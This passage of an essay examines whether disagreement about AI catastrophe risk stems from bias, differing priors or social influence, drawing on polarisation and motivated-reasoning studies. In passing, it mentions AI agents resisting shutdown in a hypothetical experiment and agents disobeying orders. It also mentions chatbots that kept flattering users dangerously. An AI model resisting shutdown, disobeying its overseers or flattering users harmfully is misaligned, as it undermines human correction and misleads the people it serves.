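Bias seems a more natural explanation when the same evidence makes one person more worried and the other less. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) show in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that correct reasoning can also produce this result. In one example, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the stronger player. Bob thinks Jones is playing white and concludes that Jones is stronger. They agree about chess and about the position on the board, but their different beliefs about who is playing white make that position evidence for opposite conclusions.

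The honesty of a source can be a third fact of this kind. Suppose an AI company announces that its newest model has passed every safety test. Ana and Ben agree on how probable such an announcement would be in each of four situations:

| | If catastrophe is coming | If it is not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company reports its tests honestly | 30% | 90% | 1/3 |
| The company hides its problems | 60% | 30% | 2 |

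The second row assumes that a company with something to hide advertises its safety more. Ben is sure the company is honest, so his estimate falls from 0.12% to 0.04%. Ana is sure it hides its problems, so her estimate rises from 20% to 33%. Neither made a mistake in responding to the announcement. To make progress, they would have to argue about the company's record of honesty, which outsiders can check more easily than the chance of catastrophe.

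If Ana and Ben disagreed only about how likely catastrophe was, and agreed on how probable the announcement was with or without it, they should use the same likelihood ratio and move in the same direction. If they move in opposite directions, either they disagree about something else or somebody has made a mistake. To see how often people could move apart without a mistake, Jern and colleagues simulated pairs of perfect reasoners with randomly chosen beliefs, in situations where a third fact mattered. Between 5% and 12% of the pairs moved apart, depending on the situation.

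This defence is also easy to abuse, because we can excuse almost any reader by imagining that they hold a suitable belief about the source. Jern and colleagues argue only that nobody had ruled out such beliefs in earlier experiments, not that the participants actually held them.

### Two studies of the death penalty

Lord, Ross and Lepper reported the best-known of those experiments in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979). They gave 48 undergraduates, some for and some against the death penalty, two fictional studies, one finding that the death penalty deters crime and the other that it does not. Both sides thought the study that agreed with them was more convincing, and their ratings of the same study differed by about 2.5 points on a 17-point scale. After reading both, supporters believed more strongly in deterrence and opponents believed in it less, even though they had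 read the same conflicting evidence.

Lord and colleagues thought it reasonable to rate a study lower when it contradicts what you have good reason to believe, just as most people would doubt a report that herbs cure cancer. They thought the mistake was to dismiss a study because of a belief and then hold that belief more firmly because the remaining study supported it.

Jern and colleagues reply that even this can be correct. They imagine a reader who puts the chance that the death penalty deters crime at 80% and thinks most experts disagree with her. She also assumes that when the experts are wrong, their bias makes a study's result no better than a coin toss. With the probabilities Jern and colleagues chose, reading one study on each side should raise her estimate to 88%. A reader with the opposite beliefs should go from 20% to 12%. Benoît and Dubra (2016) likewise argue in *A Theory of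 Rational Attitude Polarization* that the result is consistent with evaluating the evidence without bias.

This defence is limited, however, by the rule that a person's possible future estimates must average out to her present one. If the reader knows beforehand that she will find one study on each side, that knowledge should already have moved her to 88%, and reading the results should not move her further. People in the AI debate can apply the same check to themselves. Someone who opens a balanced collection of essays on AI risk expecting to finish it more convinced of her own view is not reasoning well.

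Real polarisation may also be rarer than the fame of the 1979 experiment suggests. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, a later study of responses to mixed evidence, found that participants seldom moved from a moderate position to a more extreme one. Some of what looks like polarisation is people who had no view adopting a moderate one.

To remove any motive for bias, Jern and colleagues asked 417 people about invented diseases. Everyone saw a chart of how common four diseases were and then two contradictory test results for one patient. In one group, the chart gave a good reason to dismiss one result as an error. When the researchers pointed out that the tests couldn't both be accurate, 43% of this group became more certain of their first diagnosis, compared with 22% of a control group. Nobody's friends or income depended on the diagnosis, so people can evidently grow more certain after mixed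 evidence without being motivated to. But the participants followed Bayes' rule only loosely, since without the reminder the most common response in the first group was to become less certain, at 40%.

Plous's 1991 experiment, which Jern and colleagues also reinterpret, is the one most like the AI debate. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power read about a real breakdown that staff had safely contained. Supporters became more certain that nuclear power was safe, and opponents more certain that it was unsafe. The story should reassure someone who thinks breakdowns are inevitable and judges a technology by whether people contain them, but alarm someone who thinks a safe technology wouldn't break down. Each side of the AI debate may be able to fit the attack on Hugging Face into its own account in the same way.

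### Whether ability makes bias worse

*The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) found that the American adults who knew the most science and handled numbers best were the most divided over the risk of climate change. If people disagreed about dangers because they lacked knowledge, this group should have disagreed least. The study's 1,540 participants rated the risk from 0 (none) to 10 (extreme). Egalitarian communitarians, in the terms of Kahan's value scales, gave an average of 7.4, and hierarchical individualists 3.15. Those who scored higher on tests of science knowledge and numeracy were slightly more worried among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less worried among hierarchical individualists (−0.12). The highest scorers were also the most divided over nuclear power.

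Kahan and colleagues attribute this to identity-protective cognition, and suggest that capable people are better at finding support for what their group believes. Finding such support can serve their own interests, because a person's beliefs about climate change may affect their friendships but have almost no effect on the climate. The researchers call this interpretation provisional and ask for experiments to test it.

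The correlations are also very small. They account for about 0.6% and 1.4% of the variation within each group, so ability doesn't explain most of the gap of more than four points. A single survey also can't show how anyone weighed evidence. More capable people have probably read more, and if the two groups trust different authors, unbiased reading could have moved their views further apart, as the company's announcement did with Ana and Ben. The disagreement among the well-informed participants in the 2023 project is equally weak evidence of motivated reasoning.

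An experiment by Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, came closer to showing the reasoning at work. They gave 1,111 American adults a table of results from a fictional study and asked what it showed. For some, the study was about a skin cream. Suppose that 200 patients who used the cream got better and 70 got worse, while 100 patients who didn't use it got better and 20 got worse. Many people see the 200 and conclude that the cream works. But only 74% of its users got better, compared with 83% of the others, so the cream seems to do harm. (These numbers are invented, but the real table set the same trap, and 59% of participants across the whole experiment got the answer wrong.)

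Other participants saw the same numbers in a table comparing crime in cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns with crime in cities that hadn't. The researchers decided at random whether the correct answer was that crime rose or fell. Among the most numerate tenth of participants, 75% read the skin cream table correctly, but only 57% did so with the gun table.

People did better when the correct answer suited their politics. Using a statistical model, Kahan and colleagues estimated this advantage at 45 percentage points for highly numerate people and 25 for less numerate people. They concluded that numerate people work through the figures when the obvious answer is unwelcome and stop early when it is welcome. However, the 20-point difference between the two groups' advantages had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could have been quite small.

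### Attempts to repeat the result

Other researchers have mostly failed to find the same effect of numeracy. Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021) made one much-cited attempt in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*. Researchers who preregister a study publish their plan before they collect data, which stops them from choosing the analysis that gives the most striking result. Persson later co-wrote *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, which describes the replication as finding no evidence that numerate people are more biased.

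In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) list one independent team that replicated the finding, in Australia, six that failed to, and three with mixed results. They count the 2021 replication as mixed. Kahan and Peters had argued that some earlier failures used small, unrepresentative samples. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore used a representative panel of 2,355 Americans, after checking with one of the original researchers that it would meet this objection. They also tested four political topics besides gun control.

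Numerate people read the table more accurately whether or not they would like the answer, so numeracy did not increase bias. But people were still 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their political side. *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, which asked people to judge two fictitious studies, likewise found that attitudes influenced their judgements. Its results left unclear whether numeracy strengthened this influence.

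These results make it less likely that clever people on either side of the AI debate are especially good at deceiving themselves, but those people may still be as biased as anyone else.

### Motive or prior belief

Even the 9.3 points may not come from motive. A Democrat and a Republican usually have different priors about whether gun bans reduce crime, and someone unsure whether she has read a difficult table correctly can reasonably let her prior influence her answer. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that for this kind of reason the standard experiments often can't support conclusions about motive. As in the nanotechnology experiment, researchers can't randomly assign people's political affiliation, which comes with many other beliefs. In 2019, the political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath raised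 a similar problem with research on climate beliefs.

One response is to measure people's priors and control for them. When Stagnaro and colleagues did this, the effect of political identity fell only from 9.3 to 8.1 points, while agreement with a person's prior belief had a separate effect of about 6 points. This is fairly good evidence that something besides priors is involved. It isn't conclusive, because a survey question measures a prior imperfectly, and part of the prior's effect can then look like an effect of identity.

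Allowing for priors can also hide bias, since a prior may result from years of motivated reasoning. Suppose two people start at 5%. Each sees five pieces of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 and five with a ratio of 1/2, which should cancel out. One person counts the reassuring pieces at only half strength, using a ratio of about 0.71 instead of 0.5, and ends up at 23%. The other does the same with the alarming pieces and ends up at 0.9%. Bias created the whole gap between them, but if both read the next study without bias, an experiment that measures their priors first will not detect it.

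An experiment can therefore tell us whether people treat a new piece of evidence fairly, but not how they came by their priors.

### An experiment on AI

Researchers could first ask people from both sides to estimate anonymously the chance of catastrophe. They would also ask how likely various test results would be if catastrophe were coming and if it were not. Participants would then read a report of an experiment on AI agents. In half of the copies, most of the agents resist being shut down, and in the other half hardly any do. The methods, sample size and authors' names would be the same in every copy. Participants would then rate the method's quality and estimate the chance of catastrophe again.

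People may rate an unwelcome result lower because they are biased or because they started from different beliefs, so a lower rating alone doesn't show bias. How far they change their estimates is better evidence. If the difference comes only from their priors, their new estimates should follow from their old ones and the likelihood ratios they gave before seeing the result. If they are protecting a conclusion, they should change their estimates less than this after unwelcome results and more after welcome ones.

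A sharper test is possible because people in the AI debate don't always believe what their colleagues believe or what they would like to be true. The concerned presumably don't want humanity to die out, so wishful thinking should make them receptive to good news, while loyalty to other concerned people should make them resist it. The explanations predict that different people will give a low rating to different versions of the study:

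| Participant | Private estimate | Version rated lower: priors | Version rated lower: group loyalty | Version rated lower: wishful thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety researcher | 20% | Reassuring | Reassuring | Alarming |
| AI safety researcher | 0.1% | Alarming | Reassuring | Alarming |
| Researcher with sceptical colleagues | 20% | Reassuring | Alarming | Alarming |
| Researcher with sceptical colleagues | 0.1% | Alarming | Alarming | Alarming |

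The two middle rows are the most useful for separating priors from loyalty, because the people in them privately disagree with their colleagues. They may be rare, and they may also be unusually independent, which would make loyalty look weaker than it is. Researchers could partly address this by telling a random half of all participants that colleagues will see their ratings. If that half gave ratings closer to their own group's view than the other half did, loyalty would be affecting at least what people say.

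Another design, which economists have used on other subjects, makes priors irrelevant by giving people a message from which an unbiased person would learn nothing. Each participant answers a factual question about AI, such as what share of agents disobeyed an order in a past test, with the figure she thinks is as likely to be too high as too low. Suppose she answers 30%. A computer tosses a coin to decide whether to tell her the truth or a lie, then tells her that the real share is higher than her answer. Because she thought higher and lower were equally likely, she should still think there is a 50% chance that the message is true. If concerned participants believed "higher" more often than "lower" and sceptics did the opposite, differences in priors could not explain it. However, some people would choose their middle figure badly, and the method works only for questions with a known answer,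 so it could not be used for questions about catastrophe itself.

Nobody appears to have published either kind of experiment on AI catastrophe. Neither the 2023 project nor Kestin and Soares randomly varied the evidence people received. Hoes and Gilardi did, but they measured worry, not whether people judged the evidence fairly.

One practical obstacle is recruiting enough participants. Researchers would need about 460 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the 9.3 points Stagnaro and colleagues found, and more to compare the concerned with the sceptics. The 2023 project had 22 participants. The latest AI Impacts survey had 1,580 respondents, so adding a few questions to the next one might be enough for a first test.

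## Whether a social explanation counts against a belief

Suppose researchers ran such experiments and found that a safety researcher's friends had caused her 20% estimate, or that a forecaster's colleagues had caused his 0.1% estimate. That would not make either estimate wrong. Concluding that a belief is false because of where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy. But a belief's origin can be a good reason to hold it less firmly, and an argument that gives such a reason is called a debunking argument.

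### When a cause matters

White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, starts with someone who believes Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both explains the belief and justifies it, since Owen is usually a boy's name. Some other causes explain a belief without justifying it.

Suppose Ann believes the baby is a boy because a colleague said so. If he heard it from Tom, this social cause is also good evidence. But suppose she then learns that he never asked, and calls every baby a boy until somebody corrects him. He would have said "boy" whatever the baby's sex, so his word has a likelihood ratio of 1 and Ann should go back to about 50%. If she instead concluded that the baby was a girl, she would commit the genetic fallacy.

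A cause can also be partly sensitive to the truth. If the colleague says "boy" about every boy and about half of all girls, the likelihood ratio is 2 and Ann's estimate should be

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 67%

A debunking argument therefore needs a premise about what the person would have believed if the belief had been false. This premise is easy to check for beliefs about babies but not for beliefs about AI catastrophe, so we need another way to recognise a harmful influence.

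Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, gives the example of an experiment in which participants read data on pet therapy and become convinced that it works. They then learn that a hidden message in a video had primed half of them to misread the data. A participant can't argue that she must be in the half that wasn't primed because pet therapy works, since that argument relies on the belief in question. She has a 50% chance of having misread the data and should become less confident. Somebody might have primed the experimenter too, but the experimenter needn't worry about this because she has no evidence of it.

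Vavova argues that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. An independent reason is one that doesn't rely on the belief itself or on the arguments for it. She rejects a stricter rule that would require people to lower their confidence unless they could independently show that they were reliable. Upbringing and education influence nearly everything we believe, so the stricter rule would leave very little that we could believe with confidence.

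Vavova's main real-life example is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard in 1961 more or less on a whim. He later noticed that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept the distinction between statements true by definition and statements true because of how the world is. Harvard students tended to reject it, though they knew the same arguments. Cohen considered the two schools equally good, so he had no independent reason to think the error was at Harvard, and Vavova thinks he should have become less confident. He could have kept his confidence if he had known, for example, that Harvard's leading philosopher was much more charismatic than Oxford's and swayed students more.

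White thinks cases like Cohen's are worrying only because intelligent people disagree. Vavova replies that a shared bias would be a problem even if nobody disagreed, as in a country whose dictator had brainwashed everyone.

Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI may be in a position like Cohen's, since the two staffs do similar work but seem to differ about how dangerous AI is. However, an engineer who joined Anthropic because she was already worried didn't get her worry from the company. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls a case "gray" when a belief's origin gives a person cause for concern but not enough reason to give the belief up, and argues that the person then has a reason to look into the question further. Most of the evidence about social influences on beliefs about AI seems to justify only this further inquiry.

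### Worldview or argument

Writers on AI often give a social or psychological explanation of a belief without showing that it undermines the belief. Sigal Samuel, in Vox's *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, compares the debate to a drawing that can be seen as either a rabbit or a duck. She found the case in Yudkowsky and Soares's book alarmingly convincing. Then she read people who regard AI as normal technology and found them convincing too, but she struggled to take both views seriously at once. Although the headline mentions only the doomers, she concluded that each camp has a worldview, in which assumptions, evidence, methods and values fit together so well that a faulty part is hard to spot. She advises readers to take both stories apart.

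This is good advice, but it isn't yet an objection to the case for doom. To make it one, Samuel would need to show that the story would seem convincing even if its main claims were false. The story's coherence can't show this, because true accounts are coherent too. A detective who has correctly solved a murder may find it hard to take another solution seriously. An objection based on coherence would also count against the view that AI is normal technology, and against any third story Samuel might prefer.

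A worldview can also contain arguments. Samuel reports that Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies grow AI systems by training them and don't understand how the results work, which makes unwanted behaviour hard to prevent. She gives the example of chatbots that kept flattering users in dangerous ways after companies had tried to stop them. Someone can dispute this argument without knowing anything about Yudkowsky and Soares's social world.

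Examining the story does reveal a value that many readers won't share. Yudkowsky thinks safe superintelligence would be desirable because it could help humanity settle other solar systems before the sun dies. A reader who doesn't care about distant colonies has less reason to want superintelligence, but this doesn't affect the argument that it would kill us.

Other critics address the book's reasoning directly. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on parables and analogies, give a third of the book to a story about a fictional AI, and never lay out their premises clearly. If these complaints are right, the book's case is weak no matter who believes it or why. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, likewise treats whether the book's central claim is correct as the only question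 that matters.

A belief's popularity is no better a guide to its truth than the psychology of the people who hold it. In *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, O'Connell (2026) recalls spending months, about a decade ago, among people who feared AI. He didn't believe them, but they interested him as a case of rationalism that had become "a kind of madness". He now finds that their ideas are no longer fringe. The ideas have gained support partly because AI has improved, which is evidence for one of their premises. Newspapers now repeat them too, which may also have won them support but isn't evidence for that premise.

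### Older stories of the end

In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Thelot (2026) compares fears about AI with Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world. Thelot finds the same six stages in both: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a paradise. In the AI version, the rescuers are the researchers who make superintelligence safe. Thelot also cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions of the apocalypse and concludes that the similarities make the warnings about AI "of less concern in the making of policy".

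The unstated premise is that people would tell this story about AI whether or not AI was dangerous. The long list of failed predictions gives it some support, since it shows that people readily predict the end of the world without good evidence. The six stages give it much less, because anyone who warned of a real threat to humanity would also describe terrible events, urge people to prepare and suggest a way out. Thelot's own example of a non-religious rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid, and asteroids are a real danger.

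We can roughly calculate how much the failures should count. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened in n attempts, gives 1 / (n + 2). If AI were the next item on a list of 200 failures, its chance would be

1 / 202 ≈ 0.5%

which is about four times the sceptics' median of 0.12% in the 2023 project. This isn't a serious estimate. The rule was never meant for prophecies, most of which had no evidence behind them, and if one had come true nobody would be here to add it to the list. But the calculation shows that a long record of failure can justify a low probability without justifying indifference.

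Past fears of the apocalypse also came partly from evidence and partly from other causes. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) describes how Western thinkers began to worry after the First World War that increasingly powerful weapons would destroy civilisation. They had evidence of what modern war could do, because they had seen the effects of machine guns and industrial supply lines. But they were also shocked, even though the death toll per head was similar to that of earlier great wars, because many had believed that humanity was leaving such wars behind. Their shock was little evidence about future weapons. A reader has to separate these two kinds of cause for AI as well, and comparing the structure of the stories doesn't help.

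Thelot's argument would be stronger if it named something that produces the belief whether or not the danger is real. Religion News Service suggests that some believers find talk of the end times reassuring because they feel they are on the side of the power that will bring them about, and that visions of an AI apocalypse may similarly make some people want to be the ones who control the technology. This might apply to an executive who trusts only his own company with superintelligence. It fits Soares poorly, since he puts the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone above 95% and wants nobody to build it.

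Thelot's reasoning would also undermine the essay's own warning. The essay ends with a wealthy elite entering a technological paradise while everybody else stays outside. This is an old religious theme too. In the Gospel of Luke, a rich man feasts while a beggar lies at his gate. The resemblance gives us no reason to ignore the biased hiring systems or faulty facial recognition that Thelot mentions, which researchers can test for.

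### Explaining the sceptics

People on the concerned side make debunking arguments too. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) calls sceptics "very smart, ethical human beings" and then asks why they are wrong. He says that some have no training in AI safety or are experts in a different part of AI, and that some haven't read the literature or know only weak versions of its arguments. Others, he says, have careers, reputations and shares that depend on AI developing unobstructed. He adds that people tend to be optimistic about their own risks, and that the thought of machines surpassing them may threaten their self-respect.

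Yampolskiy doesn't claim that these causes prove the sceptics wrong. He also sorts their objections into six groups and answers many of them. When sceptics say that superintelligence is centuries away, for example, he replies that learning to make it safe might take even longer. The strength of that reply doesn't depend on whether the sceptic owns shares in Nvidia.

Yampolskiy is less careful with Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, who objected that doomsday scenarios depend on long chains of conditions, any of which might fail. Yampolskiy presents this as the reaction of a professional sceptic inclined to question everything. That may explain why Shermer raised the objection, but it still needs an answer.

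His explanations also need different premises. If ignorance causes low estimates of risk, sceptics should raise theirs when they learn more. The sceptics in the 2023 project studied the case for concern for weeks and hardly changed their estimates. Ignorance is therefore a poor explanation of their views, though it may be a good one for people who have read nothing. If self-interest causes low estimates, sceptics should be less doubtful when they have nothing to gain. This is worth testing on executives, but many of the project's sceptics were generalist forecasters who didn't make their living from building AI.

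Both explanations can also be applied to the opposite side. A safety researcher's salary and reputation depend on the danger being real, just as an engineer's may depend on its being small. In *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, the blogger David Shapiro argues that prominent doomers mistook their growing fame for a sign that they were right, and that their money and status now depend on repeating the warning. Like Yampolskiy's account, this shows that someone has a motive, but not that the motive produced the belief.

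Yampolskiy's standard for expertise has a similar problem. He argues that most AI researchers are the wrong experts because they don't work on safety. But people who doubt the danger are less likely to go into safety research, so a panel chosen by his standard would contain few doubters from the start. Sceptics could make the same mistake by accepting only forecasters with good records on short-range questions.

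### Equals who disagree

Even after all this discounting, some people on both sides are honest, well informed and a long way apart. Philosophers call someone your "epistemic peer" if they have the same evidence as you and are equally good at judging it. Suppose two friends with the same record in arithmetic work out their share of a restaurant bill, and one gets £38 and the other £41. Adam Elga and David Christensen think peers should move towards each other's view, because each is equally likely to have made the mistake. Thomas Kelly argued in 2005 that the friend who calculated correctly already has the answer the evidence supports and shouldn't abandon it because the other went wrong. Vavova notes that Kelly had moved away from this strict position by 2010.

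If Ana and Ben are peers, Elga and Christensen's advice implies that Ana is too confident in her estimate of 20% and Ben in his of 0.12%. It's less clear what estimate they should both adopt. The average of the two percentages is about 10%, while the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to about 1.7%. Either way, Ben would have to raise his estimate at least fourteenfold. Participants in the 2023 project moved far less, so by this standard they were too stubborn or didn't regard their opponents as peers.

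On Kelly's early view, Ana and Ben should each believe what the evidence supports. That standard is sensible, but each of them thinks they already meet it. Unlike the friends at the restaurant, who can use a calculator, Ana and Ben have no such check. Christensen (2018), in *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case*, points out that we often have no choice but to judge our own reasoning. In one of his examples, an assessor rates a female candidate's qualifications slightly lower than a competitor's. If the assessor knows that assessors often underrate women, she must decide how far to trust her rating using the same mind that produced it.

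Deciding who is a peer may be harder than deciding how to respond when a peer disagrees. Superforecasters have better records on short-range questions, and safety researchers know more about the arguments for catastrophe. The two sides disagree about which of these matters more for predicting extinction. Ana also can't treat Ben as less reliable just because he thinks extinction is unlikely, since that would assume she is right about the question they are trying to settle.

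Ana could judge Ben on related questions, such as how far to trust long arguments or whether past technologies are a guide to AI, but they disagree about those too. If each uses their own answers, they will find each other unreliable. If Ana sets all these questions aside, she has little left to judge Ben by. Vavova's rule can't guide someone who would have to set aside everything she believes, because she would have nothing left with which to assess her own reliability. Ana and Ben are in a better position, because they agree about most things outside this dispute and could compare their records on forecasts that both accept as fair tests. That comparison could lower one person's confidence, but probably not by enough to close a gap between 20% and 0.12%.

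Under both theories, an outsider who hasn't formed a view is left with a wide range of probabilities and a reason to examine the arguments herself.

### A procedure for readers

A reader can begin by giving less weight to the word of people on either side who are under known pressures, but not to their arguments. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* takes this approach to the investor Peter Thiel, who warned that fear could lead governments to regulate AI too heavily. The article points out that Thiel has invested in AI companies, which makes his warning easy to dismiss, and then considers whether frightened democracies might adopt emergency powers and suspend freedoms. A safety researcher's warning also deserves to be assessed on its merits, after allowing for any pressures on the researcher.

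She can then return to the arguments and ask which step she doubts and what evidence would change her mind. It helps to leave complaints about people until afterwards. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander was angry enough to joke about a duel, but he answered Pinker's four arguments before turning to Pinker's conduct.

Before rejecting a view, she should state it and ask someone who holds it whether the statement is fair. Aaronson (2019), in *Book Review*, praises the journalist Tom Chivers for making sure he could repeat the arguments of people worried about AI before he criticised them. Aaronson expected some readers to conclude that Chivers secretly shared those worries. Asking is useful because people can summarise most of a view well and still misread part of it, as some sceptics in the 2023 project seem to have done.

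This doesn't always lead to agreement. In *Are AI Doomers “Calling for Violence” Against AI CEOs*, Shapira debated the investor Steven Balik about Yudkowsky's rhetoric. According to the episode's contents list, Shapira passed an "ideological Turing test", which requires stating an opponent's view as convincingly as the opponent would. The section on common ground that follows lasts just over a minute.

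Finally, the reader can look for policies that make sense at both probabilities. Some sceptics call even a 1% risk too high to accept, so a low estimate needn't mean opposition to precautions. The table assumes a world population of eight billion and treats the catastrophe as extinction. The last column shows the effect of a policy that cut the risk by a tenth.

| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Expected lives saved by the policy |
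|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 9.6 million | about 1 million |
| 1% | 80 million | 8 million |
| 20% | 1.6 billion | 160 million |

Suppose that independent testing would achieve this cut but delay some medical advances, and that 100,000 people would die because of the delay. The testing would be worth doing at all three probabilities. A long worldwide halt that achieved the same cut but led to 50 million deaths would be worth doing only at 20%. Ana and Ben could therefore both support the testing while still disagreeing about the halt.

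They would still have to agree that testing reduces the risk. Ben may think that humanity will survive because killing everyone is extremely difficult, in which case testing AI systems for bad goals would change little. He might also prefer to spend the money on preventing nuclear war or pandemics. But he and Ana can investigate how well a test detects dangerous behaviour, and what it costs, without first agreeing on the chance of extinction.
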